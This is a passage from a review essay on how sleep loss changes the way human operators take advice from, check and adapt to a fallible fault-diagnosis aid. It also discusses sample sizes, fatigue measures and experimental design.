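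Giving the mediocre adviser more weight may have been reasonable. The sleep-deprived participants' own first estimates were wrong by 52 percent on average, about as much as that adviser's. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them usually works better than keeping either, and even the tired participants moved only a third of the way toward the adviser's estimate. With the good adviser, they improved enough to finish as accurate as the rested group. Häusser and colleagues suggest that they relied more on advice to make up for their tiredness, but could not test this because they did not measure participants' confidence.

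The difference may have another explanation, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. A participant who moves from 400 km to 350 km after seeing advice of 500 km also scores 50 percent, despite moving away from the advice. Suppose tired people change their estimates more erratically, by 40 km up or down. Someone who ignores the advice would then score 40 percent instead of 0. Someone who moves halfway would score 90 percent on some trials and 10 percent on others, which still averages 50. Erratic changes would therefore raise the score mainly for advice that people mostly ignore, which could explain why the difference appeared with the mediocre adviser.

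The greater improvement with the good adviser is evidence against this, since random changes should not make estimates more accurate. But the sleep-deprived group began with slightly worse estimates and so had more room to improve. The researchers do not report how often participants moved away from the advice, which would help settle the matter.

A more recent preprint, *Sleep Deprivation Disrupts the Gatekeeping Role of Confidence in Belief Updating*, weakens the simple account of deference. It reports two experiments, with 36 and 49 people, who received feedback from peers both when rested and after 24 hours awake. Sleep loss made them change their beliefs more, whether the peers agreed or disagreed with them, and deference doesn't explain why people would abandon a belief their peers share. High confidence normally makes people hold on to a belief, but this effect was weaker after a night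 awake.

No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 on how sleep-deprived people use advice from an AI system.

### Advice that an operator can check

A participant estimating the distance from Dublin to Helsinki had only memory and the adviser's number, so they could give the number more weight without neglecting evidence they might have looked up. An operator who relies on AFIRA's diagnosis, however, may skip a check that would have exposed an error. Sleep loss could make people give more weight to advice they cannot check but also check more when they can.

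Following the adviser also saved participants no work, whereas accepting AFIRA's diagnosis unchecked does save operators work. Participants could choose a distance between their own estimate and the adviser's, but an operator deciding whether to order a repair to a blocked valve has no middle option.

The order of events may also matter. In the distance task, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas AFIRA identifies the fault as soon as the alarm sounds, so the operator may never form an independent opinion for the aid to change.

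The distance experiment is therefore most relevant when an operator has looked at the evidence and is still unsure, or when nobody can confirm an aid's forecast in time. Even then, it suggests little change for an aid as reliable as AFIRA, which is more like the good adviser than the mediocre one.

The amount of information people gather before deciding is a closer parallel to checking. *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020) measured this in two experiments. Partial sleep loss made people decide on less information and take more risks, but a single night awake, tested in 32 people, did not have that general effect. This is consistent with the Berlin result, where students did not check less after a night awake. Operators who sleep too little for several nights might behave differently from those who miss a single night.

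Sleep-deprived people sometimes favour other information over advice. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, compared 20 students who had stayed awake all night with 19 who had slept at home. The sleep-deprived students were more likely to rate an unattractive product as poor quality despite a favourable review. They may have judged by whatever was easiest to take in, which was the product's appearance in this study but would be AFIRA's message on an AutoCAMS screen.

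The same students were also more likely to skip instructions. This matters because half the Berlin students were spending a night without sleep when they heard the warning to check AFIRA.

#### Weighing what the readings show

After operators open the readings, they still have to weigh them against the aid's record. Suppose AFIRA is right 95 percent of the time, so the odds that a diagnosis is correct are 19 to 1. The operator sees a tank level that is 50 times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. Dividing 19 by 50 gives odds of 0.38 to 1, or about a 28 percent chance that AFIRA is right, so the operator should reject its diagnosis.

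An operator who gives new evidence only half its proper weight would divide 19 by the square root of 50, which is about 7. The operator would then put the odds that AFIRA is right at 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent, and accept its wrong diagnosis even after doing every check. The figures are invented, but they show how sleep loss could cause commission errors without reducing verification.

It is uncertain whether sleep loss shifts people's judgements in this way. In *The effects of total sleep deprivation on bayesian updating*, Dickinson and Drummond (2008) had people combine prior odds with new evidence when rested and after total sleep deprivation. Sleep loss changed how much weight they gave each but not the accuracy of their choices. In the first experiment of *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information*, people relied less on both kinds of information after short sleep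 but showed no significant change after total sleep deprivation. Neither experiment involved a decision aid, and both gave people the evidence instead of making them look for it.

### Balloons and gambles

The Berlin researchers cited two experiments to support their suggestion that tiredness makes people more cautious. One, Killgore's *Effects of sleep deprivation and morningness-eveningness traits on risk-taking* (2007), used the Balloon Analog Risk Task. Players earn more each time they pump up a balloon on a screen and can stop and collect at any time, but they lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts.

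Fifty-four adults did the task when rested, after 23 hours awake, and again after 12 hours of recovery sleep. They took fewer risks after the night awake than in the other two sessions, and their questionnaire answers changed in the same direction. Since risk-taking rose again after recovery, repeating the task does not explain the drop. Morning and evening types responded alike.

In the other experiment, by Chaumet and colleagues (2009), 24 people stayed awake for up to 36 hours after a week of either confinement or a baseline routine. They reported less willingness to take risks during the night. The next day, their willingness stayed low if they had been confined but rose again if they had not, even though they had been awake longer by then. The body clock may therefore have caused part of the overnight drop. These results come from a questionnaire, so they reflect what people said about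 themselves.

Most of the research, however, links sleep loss to riskier decisions. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review that found this link in 25 of 32 studies. That count may exaggerate the evidence, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* raises this concern, and found no change in gambling after two nights of short sleep.

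Results conflict even on the balloon task. *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation* (Killgore, Kamimori and Balkin, 2011) reported more risk-taking among 25 adults who had lost much more sleep. The scoping review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* lists a brain-imaging experiment in which 56 people played a modified version of the task and took about as many risks after a sleepless night as when rested. Men and women may also respond differently. *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction* (Lim, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) found that sleep loss made women more cautious about gains and men more willing to gamble over losses.

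*Sleep deprivation biases economic risk-taking* (Bownds, 2011) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Venkatraman and others that used monetary gambles. After a night awake, people's choices shifted from limiting losses toward seeking gains, and brain scans showed stronger responses to winning and weaker ones to losing. The shift was unrelated to how much their performance had declined on the PVT, a reaction-time test. If the same is true of operators, a reaction-time test will not identify those whose attitude to risk has changed.

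Tasks also differ in whether caution takes extra effort. In the balloon task, the cautious choice is to stop pumping, which is less work, so a sleepy player who gives up early looks careful. With AFIRA, the cautious choice is to open more readings, which is more work.

The balloon results are therefore weak support for the Berlin researchers' explanation. Sleep loss may even make people less willing to work for a reward, a result by Libedinsky and others that *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* mentions in its introduction. An operator affected this way would check less, even if they became more cautious with balloons.

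Accepting a diagnosis without checking it is certain to save a little time but risks an occasional failed repair. People who respond more strongly to gains and less to losses should find that attractive. The Berlin students did the opposite, so either their attitude to risk had not changed in this way or something else, such as the instruction to verify, mattered more.

Some experiments that seem to measure risk-taking also measure learning. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks pay best in the long run. According to the review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, sleep-deprived people are less able to learn this. They may keep choosing bad decks because they have not connected the losses with their choices, even if they are no more willing to take risks.

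### When the correct answers change

Paul Whitney and his colleagues at Washington State University studied this kind of learning in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They kept 26 adults in a laboratory for six days and nights and randomly chose 13 to stay awake for 62 hours. All 26 did the same task at the start, after two nights of sleep loss or normal sleep, and after two nights of recovery.

Participants saw a series of numbers and had to learn from the results which ones to respond to and which to ignore. They had less than a second to decide, and won or lost pretend money each time. Then, without warning, the experimenters reversed the rule, so that participants had to respond to the numbers they had learned to ignore and ignore the others.

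Rested participants caught on to the rule change within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleep-deprived participants had almost no success even after 40, according to Ferguson's university news article *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. The sleep-deprived participants had also found it harder to learn the original rule.

The sleep-deprived participants' skin showed a weaker electrical response to the results of their choices, a sign that wins and losses affected them less. Whitney's group calls this feedback blunting. The participants' attention also lapsed more often, as expected, but this did not explain their failure to adapt. Sleep loss had no significant effect on a separate test of working memory.

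#### An aid that becomes unreliable

Suppose AFIRA has been right for weeks and then, after a software fault, begins to misdiagnose half the problems. Operators' habit of accepting its diagnoses, which had served them well, is now a bad one. If operators respond as these participants did, a rested operator should start checking more after one or two failed repairs, while a sleep-deprived operator may notice the failures but still accept what AFIRA displays.

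In AutoCAMS, each wrong repair takes 60 seconds. If the rested operator changed after two failed repairs and the tired one after six, to use invented numbers, the tired operator would spend at least four more minutes controlling the cabin by hand.

The same insensitivity could also make tired operators slow to notice that engineers had fixed the aid, so they might keep rejecting good advice.

The prediction applies only after the aid has begun to fail, because until then an operator has no bad results to learn from. The Berlin students' success in rejecting the first wrong diagnosis at night therefore does not contradict Whitney and his co-workers. The experiment also could not show whether the students adapted afterwards, because AFIRA was unavailable in the next block and the session then ended. To test adaptation, experimenters would have to give sleep-deprived and rested people several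 wrong diagnoses and compare how quickly each group's checking increases.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in AutoCAMS. The Berlin students had been awake for about 23 hours when AFIRA failed, rather than 62, and had far more than a second to decide. The alarm stays red after a wrong repair, which is harder to overlook than a lost bet of pretend money. Most importantly, operators can detect a wrong diagnosis from the readings even if they have learned nothing from earlier failures, whereas the results were the only clue in the number task.

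The length of sleep deprivation may matter less than it seems. Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025), in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, describe a follow-up in which people awake for 30.5 hours still failed to adapt on a version of the task that demanded less memory.

In their own experiment, 36 people were to spend one week with five hours in bed each night and another with nine. They then chose repeatedly between two islands, one that gave a reward 70 percent of the time and one that did so 30 percent of the time. Which island was better could change on any trial. This task is more like using an imperfect aid than Whitney's is, because one bad result could be bad luck and did not prove that the better island had changed.

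After short sleep, participants chose more erratically and chased recent rewards, but were about as accurate as after normal sleep. The experimenters had told them that the islands could switch. In *Predictions under sleep restriction*, participants did not know that the probabilities would change, and the sleep-restricted group adapted less well than the rested group.

The two tasks differ in other ways, so the warning may not explain the different results. If it does, telling operators that a reliable aid can deteriorate could help them notice when this happens. An experiment with AFIRA could test this by warning only half of its sleep-deprived participants.

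## Sample size, fatigue measures and other limits on the evidence

Researchers have run three experiments in which people used a fallible decision aid after a night awake or near the circadian low.

| Experiment | Participants | Hours awake | Time of day | Fatigue measures, rested to tired | Wrong recommendations per person | Trust measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, fault diagnosis | 32 students | 2–6 and 20–24 | 10 a.m.–2 p.m. and 4–8 a.m. | Sleepiness 2.44 to 4.67 (of 7); mean PVT time 293 to 309 ms | 1 | No |
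| Clegg and colleagues, fault diagnosis | 49 people | Not reported | 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. | None | 1 | No |
| Smith and colleagues, target cueing | 36 military personnel | 0 to about 24 | 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. | Sleepiness 4.0 to 8.1 (of 9); modelled alertness 83 to 58 (of 100) | Several per session, number withheld | Yes |

### One answer per person

Each Berlin student completed two four-hour sessions, but the experiment produced only 32 yes-or-no results on commission errors, 16 by day and 16 at night, because an operator can experience a first automation failure only once.

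Suppose that sleep loss does make operators more careful, but less dramatically than in Berlin, so that the share who follow a wrong diagnosis falls from 44 percent to 25 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 0.44 and 0.25, the formula gives 94 people per group, and correcting for small counts raises this to a little over 100 (author's calculation). With 16 people per group, the chance of detecting that fall in the error rate is only about 11 percent.

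Small experiments that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only a large difference is significant in a small sample. With groups of 16, the smallest difference that is significant under Fisher's exact test is five errors against none, or 31 percentage points. If the true fall is 19 points, every significant result in that direction must overstate it, and those results would show an average fall of about 47 points (author's calculation).

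The Berlin result, seven errors against one, only just passes that test. The fall is 38 percentage points, but a 95 percent interval for the true fall runs from about 7 to 61 points (author's calculation). A repetition with 100 people in each group could easily find that the effect is real but half as large.

Selective publication of positive results makes the exaggeration worse. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, Lim and Dinges (2010) tried to counter this by asking eight sleep laboratories for unpublished data, and one supplied some. There are so few experiments on decision aids that a single unpublished one could change the overall findings considerably.

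The samples are not unusually small for sleep research. Most of the experiments that Lim and Dinges combined had fewer than 30 participants, because someone has to supervise each volunteer all night. In a reaction-time test, each person gives dozens of responses, so 20 people can be enough to show that sleep loss slows them down. But each person can experience an aid's first failure only once, so the same 20 people would provide only 20 observations of how operators respond to it.

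Target cueing avoids this limit because each navy participant judged several wrong cues. However, Smith and colleagues got less information than the same number of answers from different people would have given them, because answers from one person resemble each other. As an invented example, if 36 people each judged eight wrong cues, and the answers from any one person had a correlation of 0.3, the 288 answers would estimate the average error rate about as precisely as one answer each from 93 different people. Comparing each person's answers by day and by night recovers some of the lost precision, because a person's general readiness to accept cues affects both sessions.

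Operators' responses to repeated errors cannot show how they would treat an aid that has never failed. After a few errors, operators know that the software makes mistakes and have a reason to check all its output, however tired they are. Experimenters could study both situations by giving a large group a long run of correct diagnoses, then one wrong diagnosis, then several more wrong ones. They would analyse the first error separately and use the later ones to study how checking changes.

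### What the fatigue measures miss

The Berlin students rated themselves nearly twice as sleepy at night as by day, but their average PVT reaction time rose by only 16 milliseconds. One possible reason is that an average poorly reflects how sleep loss affects attention. Sleepy people often respond at close to their normal speed, then take more than 500 milliseconds to respond, which sleep researchers call a lapse.

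In a test with 90 responses, the average response time rises by 16 milliseconds if a person is slightly slow throughout and every response takes 16 milliseconds longer. It rises by the same amount if the person stops paying attention three times, making three responses 480 milliseconds slower and leaving the other 87 unchanged.

The Berlin researchers did not report lapses, but the average of the slowest tenth of reactions rose by only 29 milliseconds. Three long lapses in a 90-response test would have raised that average by more than 100 milliseconds, so most of the students were probably a little slow when they took the test and had few lapses.

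Average performance can improve even as people tire. *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* reports that when people worked for about 50 minutes without a break, their average reaction times fell with practice, while the variability of those times, relative to the average, increased with mental fatigue. The study did not involve sleep loss.

For comparison, Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues, in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance* (2024), gave a ten-minute PVT to 62 people in Cologne after normal sleep and after about 24 hours awake. The average number of lapses rose from 1.76 to 9.40. Response speed, the inverse of reaction time, fell from 3.89 to 3.36 per second, or about 14 percent. Inverting the average reaction times from Berlin gives a fall of only about 5 percent, from 3.41 to 3.24 per second, though the inverse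 of an average time is not quite the same as an average speed.

The Berlin students may have been less impaired. They took the test after about 20 hours awake, whereas the Cologne participants took it between 7 and 9 a.m. after 24 hours awake. The Cologne researchers also banned caffeine during the study and for a week beforehand.

#### One test before a long session

The Berlin students took the PVT only at the start of each session. People can rouse themselves for a short test and still become drowsy later, and the students' rising sleepiness ratings suggest that the PVT underestimates how impaired they were by the end of the night.

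A single test also cannot show whether a student's attention was lapsing when he or she left a reading unopened. Repeating the PVT between blocks would help, but it would interrupt the work and might make the students more alert. Wong and colleagues propose building a similar reaction-time test into the task.

The Berlin researchers scored clicks on the AutoCAMS "communication link" icon only while a fault was present. Scoring the clicks between faults would give a record of alertness throughout the night, though a rough one, since 30 minutes without a fault contain only about 60 clicks.

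Basner and Dinges (2011) argue in *Maximizing sensitivity of the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) to sleep loss* that choosing sensitive scores and a suitable test length reduces the number of participants researchers need to detect a change in alertness.

#### Sleepiness ratings

A sleepiness rating takes a few seconds, so experimenters can ask for one after every block. It also measures how sleepy operators feel, which the PVT does not. If tired operators check more because they know they are tired, these ratings may predict their checking better than PVT reaction times do.

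But participants know they have been up all night, and they can guess that the researchers expect them to feel sleepy. Ratings also depend partly on mood, and *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, concluded that sleep loss affects mood more than it affects either thinking or movement. The large change in the Berlin ratings and the small change in reaction time are consistent with this.

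People may also repeat an earlier answer without much thought, as some navy participants perhaps did. A rating of 6 can mean different things to different people, but comparing each person's ratings with their own daytime rating largely corrects for this.

#### Modelled alertness

Smith and colleagues used the Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness (SAFTE) model to predict each participant's alertness from their sleep record. The model accounts for accumulated sleep loss, grogginess after waking and the time of day, and it gives a score for every hour without interrupting participants. Earlier research found that its scores were related to sleepiness ratings, performance and accident risk.

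The model's score is a prediction based on sleep history, so two operators who sleep and wake at the same times get about the same score, even if one has 20 lapses that night and the other has none. A low score at 7 a.m. therefore confirms that a participant stayed awake, but not that the participant was impaired.

The model's predictions also differed from the participants' ratings in the navy experiment. Participants rated themselves about equally sleepy before the 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. sessions on the first day, but the model predicted higher alertness in the evening. Toward the end of the night, predicted alertness began to recover slightly while participants continued to feel sleepier. A PVT at each session would have helped show which measure was more accurate.

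### Hours awake and the time of day

Long wakefulness and the circadian low may worsen each other's effects. According to Clegg and colleagues, a 2015 meta-analysis by Wickens, Hutchins, Laux and Sebok found that sleep deprivation reduced performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. It also found considerably smaller losses on complex tasks than on simple tests of reaction time and vigilance.

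If that is right, it is unsurprising that the Colorado experiment found little. Testing people in the afternoon after a night without sleep would also underestimate the effects on someone who is both sleep-deprived and at the low point of the body clock.

Lim and Dinges combined results from 70 articles on people who had been awake for up to 48 hours. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare different tests. Sleep loss increased lapses in simple attention by 0.78 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person lapses more often than about 78 percent of rested people. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

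Differences in time awake helped explain why accuracy results varied across studies, but not why speed results did. Lim and Dinges suggest that much of the remaining variation comes from differences between the tests.

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* likewise reports larger effects on alertness ratings and sustained attention than on working memory and the control of thinking. In *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance*, Koslowsky and Babkoff found that sleep loss was more strongly related to performance on work-paced tasks than on self-paced ones. Checking a diagnosis in AutoCAMS is fairly complex and partly self-paced, so these findings suggest that one night awake may have a small effect on checking accuracy.

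If sleep loss changes a score by only 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment that compares separate groups needs about 175 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change (author's calculation). Neither meta-analysis establishes which direction to expect for the effect of sleep loss on people using decision aids. Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making because the measures were too different to combine, and most of the tests they included had no adviser whose mistakes a participant could catch.

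#### A design that separates the two influences

Experimenters could vary time awake and time of day independently by assigning people to four sleep schedules.

| Time awake at the test | Test at 5 a.m. | Test at 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Sleep from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. | Sleep from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. |
| 21 hours | Sleep from midnight to 8 a.m., then stay up | Sleep from noon to 8 p.m., then stay up |

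Everyone would have the same eight hours in bed. Researchers could measure the effect of time awake by comparing people tested at the same hour, and the effect of the hour by comparing people who had been awake equally long. If 21 hours awake changed checking much more at 5 a.m. than at 5 p.m., time awake and time of day would be reinforcing each other.

The weakness is that people sleep badly at unusual times, so a volunteer sent to bed at 6 p.m. might lie awake until 10 p.m. Researchers would have to record how long each volunteer actually slept. Giving volunteers several weeks to adjust would not solve the problem, because their body clocks might shift with the schedule and 5 a.m. would no longer be their low point.

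Sleep researchers use a more thorough method called forced desynchrony. Volunteers live in dim light, without clocks or daylight, on a day of perhaps 28 hours. The body clock cannot adjust to so long a day and keeps to roughly 24 hours, so each bedtime falls about four hours later in its cycle. After six such days, volunteers have worked at almost every combination of body-clock time and time awake, up to about 19 hours awake. A longer artificial day would allow researchers to test longer periods awake.

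Forced desynchrony suits the study of routine checking, because the same person can verify many correct diagnoses under each condition. Studying the first failure would still require separate groups. With 100 people on each of the four schedules, that experiment would need 400 volunteers.

### When practice hides the effect of sleep loss

People may improve at an unfamiliar task quickly enough to hide the effects of a sleepless night. Wong and colleagues trained nine people on a simulator that NASA astronauts use to practise capturing an incoming spacecraft with a robotic arm. After five training sessions on separate days, the participants stayed awake for 28 hours and did 12 captures every three or four hours.

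As the night went on, participants aligned better with the target, took less time, and succeeded more often. But on a five-minute PVT after each session, their reactions slowed and their lapses increased. They made slightly more successful captures when they felt sleepier (a correlation of 0.24), presumably because sleepiness and skill both increased over the night.

After the researchers adjusted for learning, the only change left in robotic performance was a slowing during the night at one of the four difficulty levels. Nobody did the same series of captures after normal sleep, so it is impossible to tell how much more the participants would have improved if rested. A staff member also told them after each capture how well they had done and what had gone wrong, which would have helped them learn and perhaps kept them interested.

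Piechowski and colleagues controlled for practice better in their experiment in Cologne. All 62 participants learned to dock a simulated spacecraft, then did so once when rested and once after a night awake, with the order varied between participants. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.78 when they were rested and 0.74 when they were sleep-deprived. Average accuracy also rose from 0.73 in the first session to 0.79 in the second. Practice therefore made a larger difference than sleep loss, and a study in which everyone worked rested first might have missed the harm from sleep loss.

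The harm appeared only on the two most difficult levels, where participants had to complete a full docking. This calls for caution about the general finding that sleep loss impairs performance less on complex tasks. A novel and absorbing task may help people stay alert, but a hard one also leaves them less spare capacity. Participants whose PVT responses slowed most also lost the most docking accuracy, but the two were unrelated in Wong's much smaller study.

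Balancing the order of sessions cancels out practice effects only if people learn equally well whether rested or short of sleep. Results from Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may not. Eight people controlled small simulated satellites after three days of either sufficient or restricted sleep. In the second session, those who had been rested in the first kept their satellites going for an average of 56.1 seconds, compared with 42.7 seconds for those who had started on short sleep.

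Training all participants until they stop improving would remove most of the practice effect. It would also make the task less novel, so tired operators might find it harder to stay interested. That would be an advantage for research on real control rooms, where the work is seldom new.

### Vulnerable and resistant people

Some people lapse repeatedly after one night awake, while others perform almost as well as usual. Among the Cologne participants, the standard deviation of lapses was 4.02 after normal sleep and 9.76 after a night awake. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* cites an estimate that lasting differences in vulnerability between people account for 58 percent of the variation in PVT lapses during total sleep deprivation.

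These differences matter most when separate groups face the failure. If a quarter of people are highly vulnerable, a random group of 16 would contain four of them on average, but about 39 percent of such groups would contain two or fewer, or six or more (author's calculation). A night group with only two vulnerable people might reject a wrong diagnosis more often than a typical group. Experimenters could balance the groups by first testing everyone's response to a sleepless night, but this would add another night in the laboratory.

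Averages can also hide a few people who do badly, and an employer would want to know about them. The Berlin students opened 97 percent of the necessary readings at night. This could mean that every student missed a reading occasionally, or that 29 students opened every reading and three opened only about two-thirds.

### Laboratory volunteers and real operators

Researchers choose healthy people with regular sleep, partly for safety and partly to reduce unexplained variation. The Berlin researchers excluded extreme evening types, so the result may not apply to such people, who may be more willing to take night work.

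Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who had stayed up all night in the previous year, which would rule out most night workers. Their participants also spent a week on a regular schedule with eight hours in bed, whereas many night workers start a shift after several days of poor sleep. Piechowski and colleagues warn that results from one night without sleep might not apply to long-term sleep loss, and that motivation may protect people less as the sleep loss continues.

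The students in Berlin had used AFIRA for only a few hours when it failed, but an operator at work may have used the same aid for years. Long experience could make the necessary checks almost automatic, or it could make them seem a waste of time. The navy participants were trained for their work, but they judged circles on sonar images, so comparing them with the students cannot show how expertise affects the way people check a diagnosis.

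All three experiments paid participants: €150 in Berlin, $45 for three sessions in Colorado and $525 in the navy study. The published descriptions mention no bonus for catching the aid's errors. Some volunteers will have worked hard out of interest or pride, while others may mainly have wanted to finish. A bonus for each correct repair would at least give everyone the same incentive, though it might make them check more carefully than operators do on an ordinary night shift.

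AutoCAMS is a simulation, so accepting a wrong diagnosis harms nobody, whereas on a real spacecraft it could kill the crew. Real danger might make a tired operator check more than the students did. On the other hand, volunteers know that someone is recording what they do, and in Berlin the experimenters had warned them to check. An operator working alone at night, after many uneventful shifts, has fewer reminders to check and might do so less often.

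Real operators also work with other people. Wong's group cites research in which sleep-deprived surgical staff communicated less with their teams during simulated operations. A second operator might catch a wrong diagnosis that the first has accepted, but only if one of them mentions it. An experiment with one person at a screen cannot measure whether that happens.

Records from working control rooms could fill part of the gap. If the software logged which readings operators opened before accepting a diagnosis, researchers could compare thousands of routine alarms by day and by night. For operators on rotating shifts, they could compare each person's day and night records. Researchers could not randomly assign faults to shifts, however, and night crews may be smaller or do different work. They would have to compare the same types of fault under similar staffing before attributing a difference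 in checking to fatigue.
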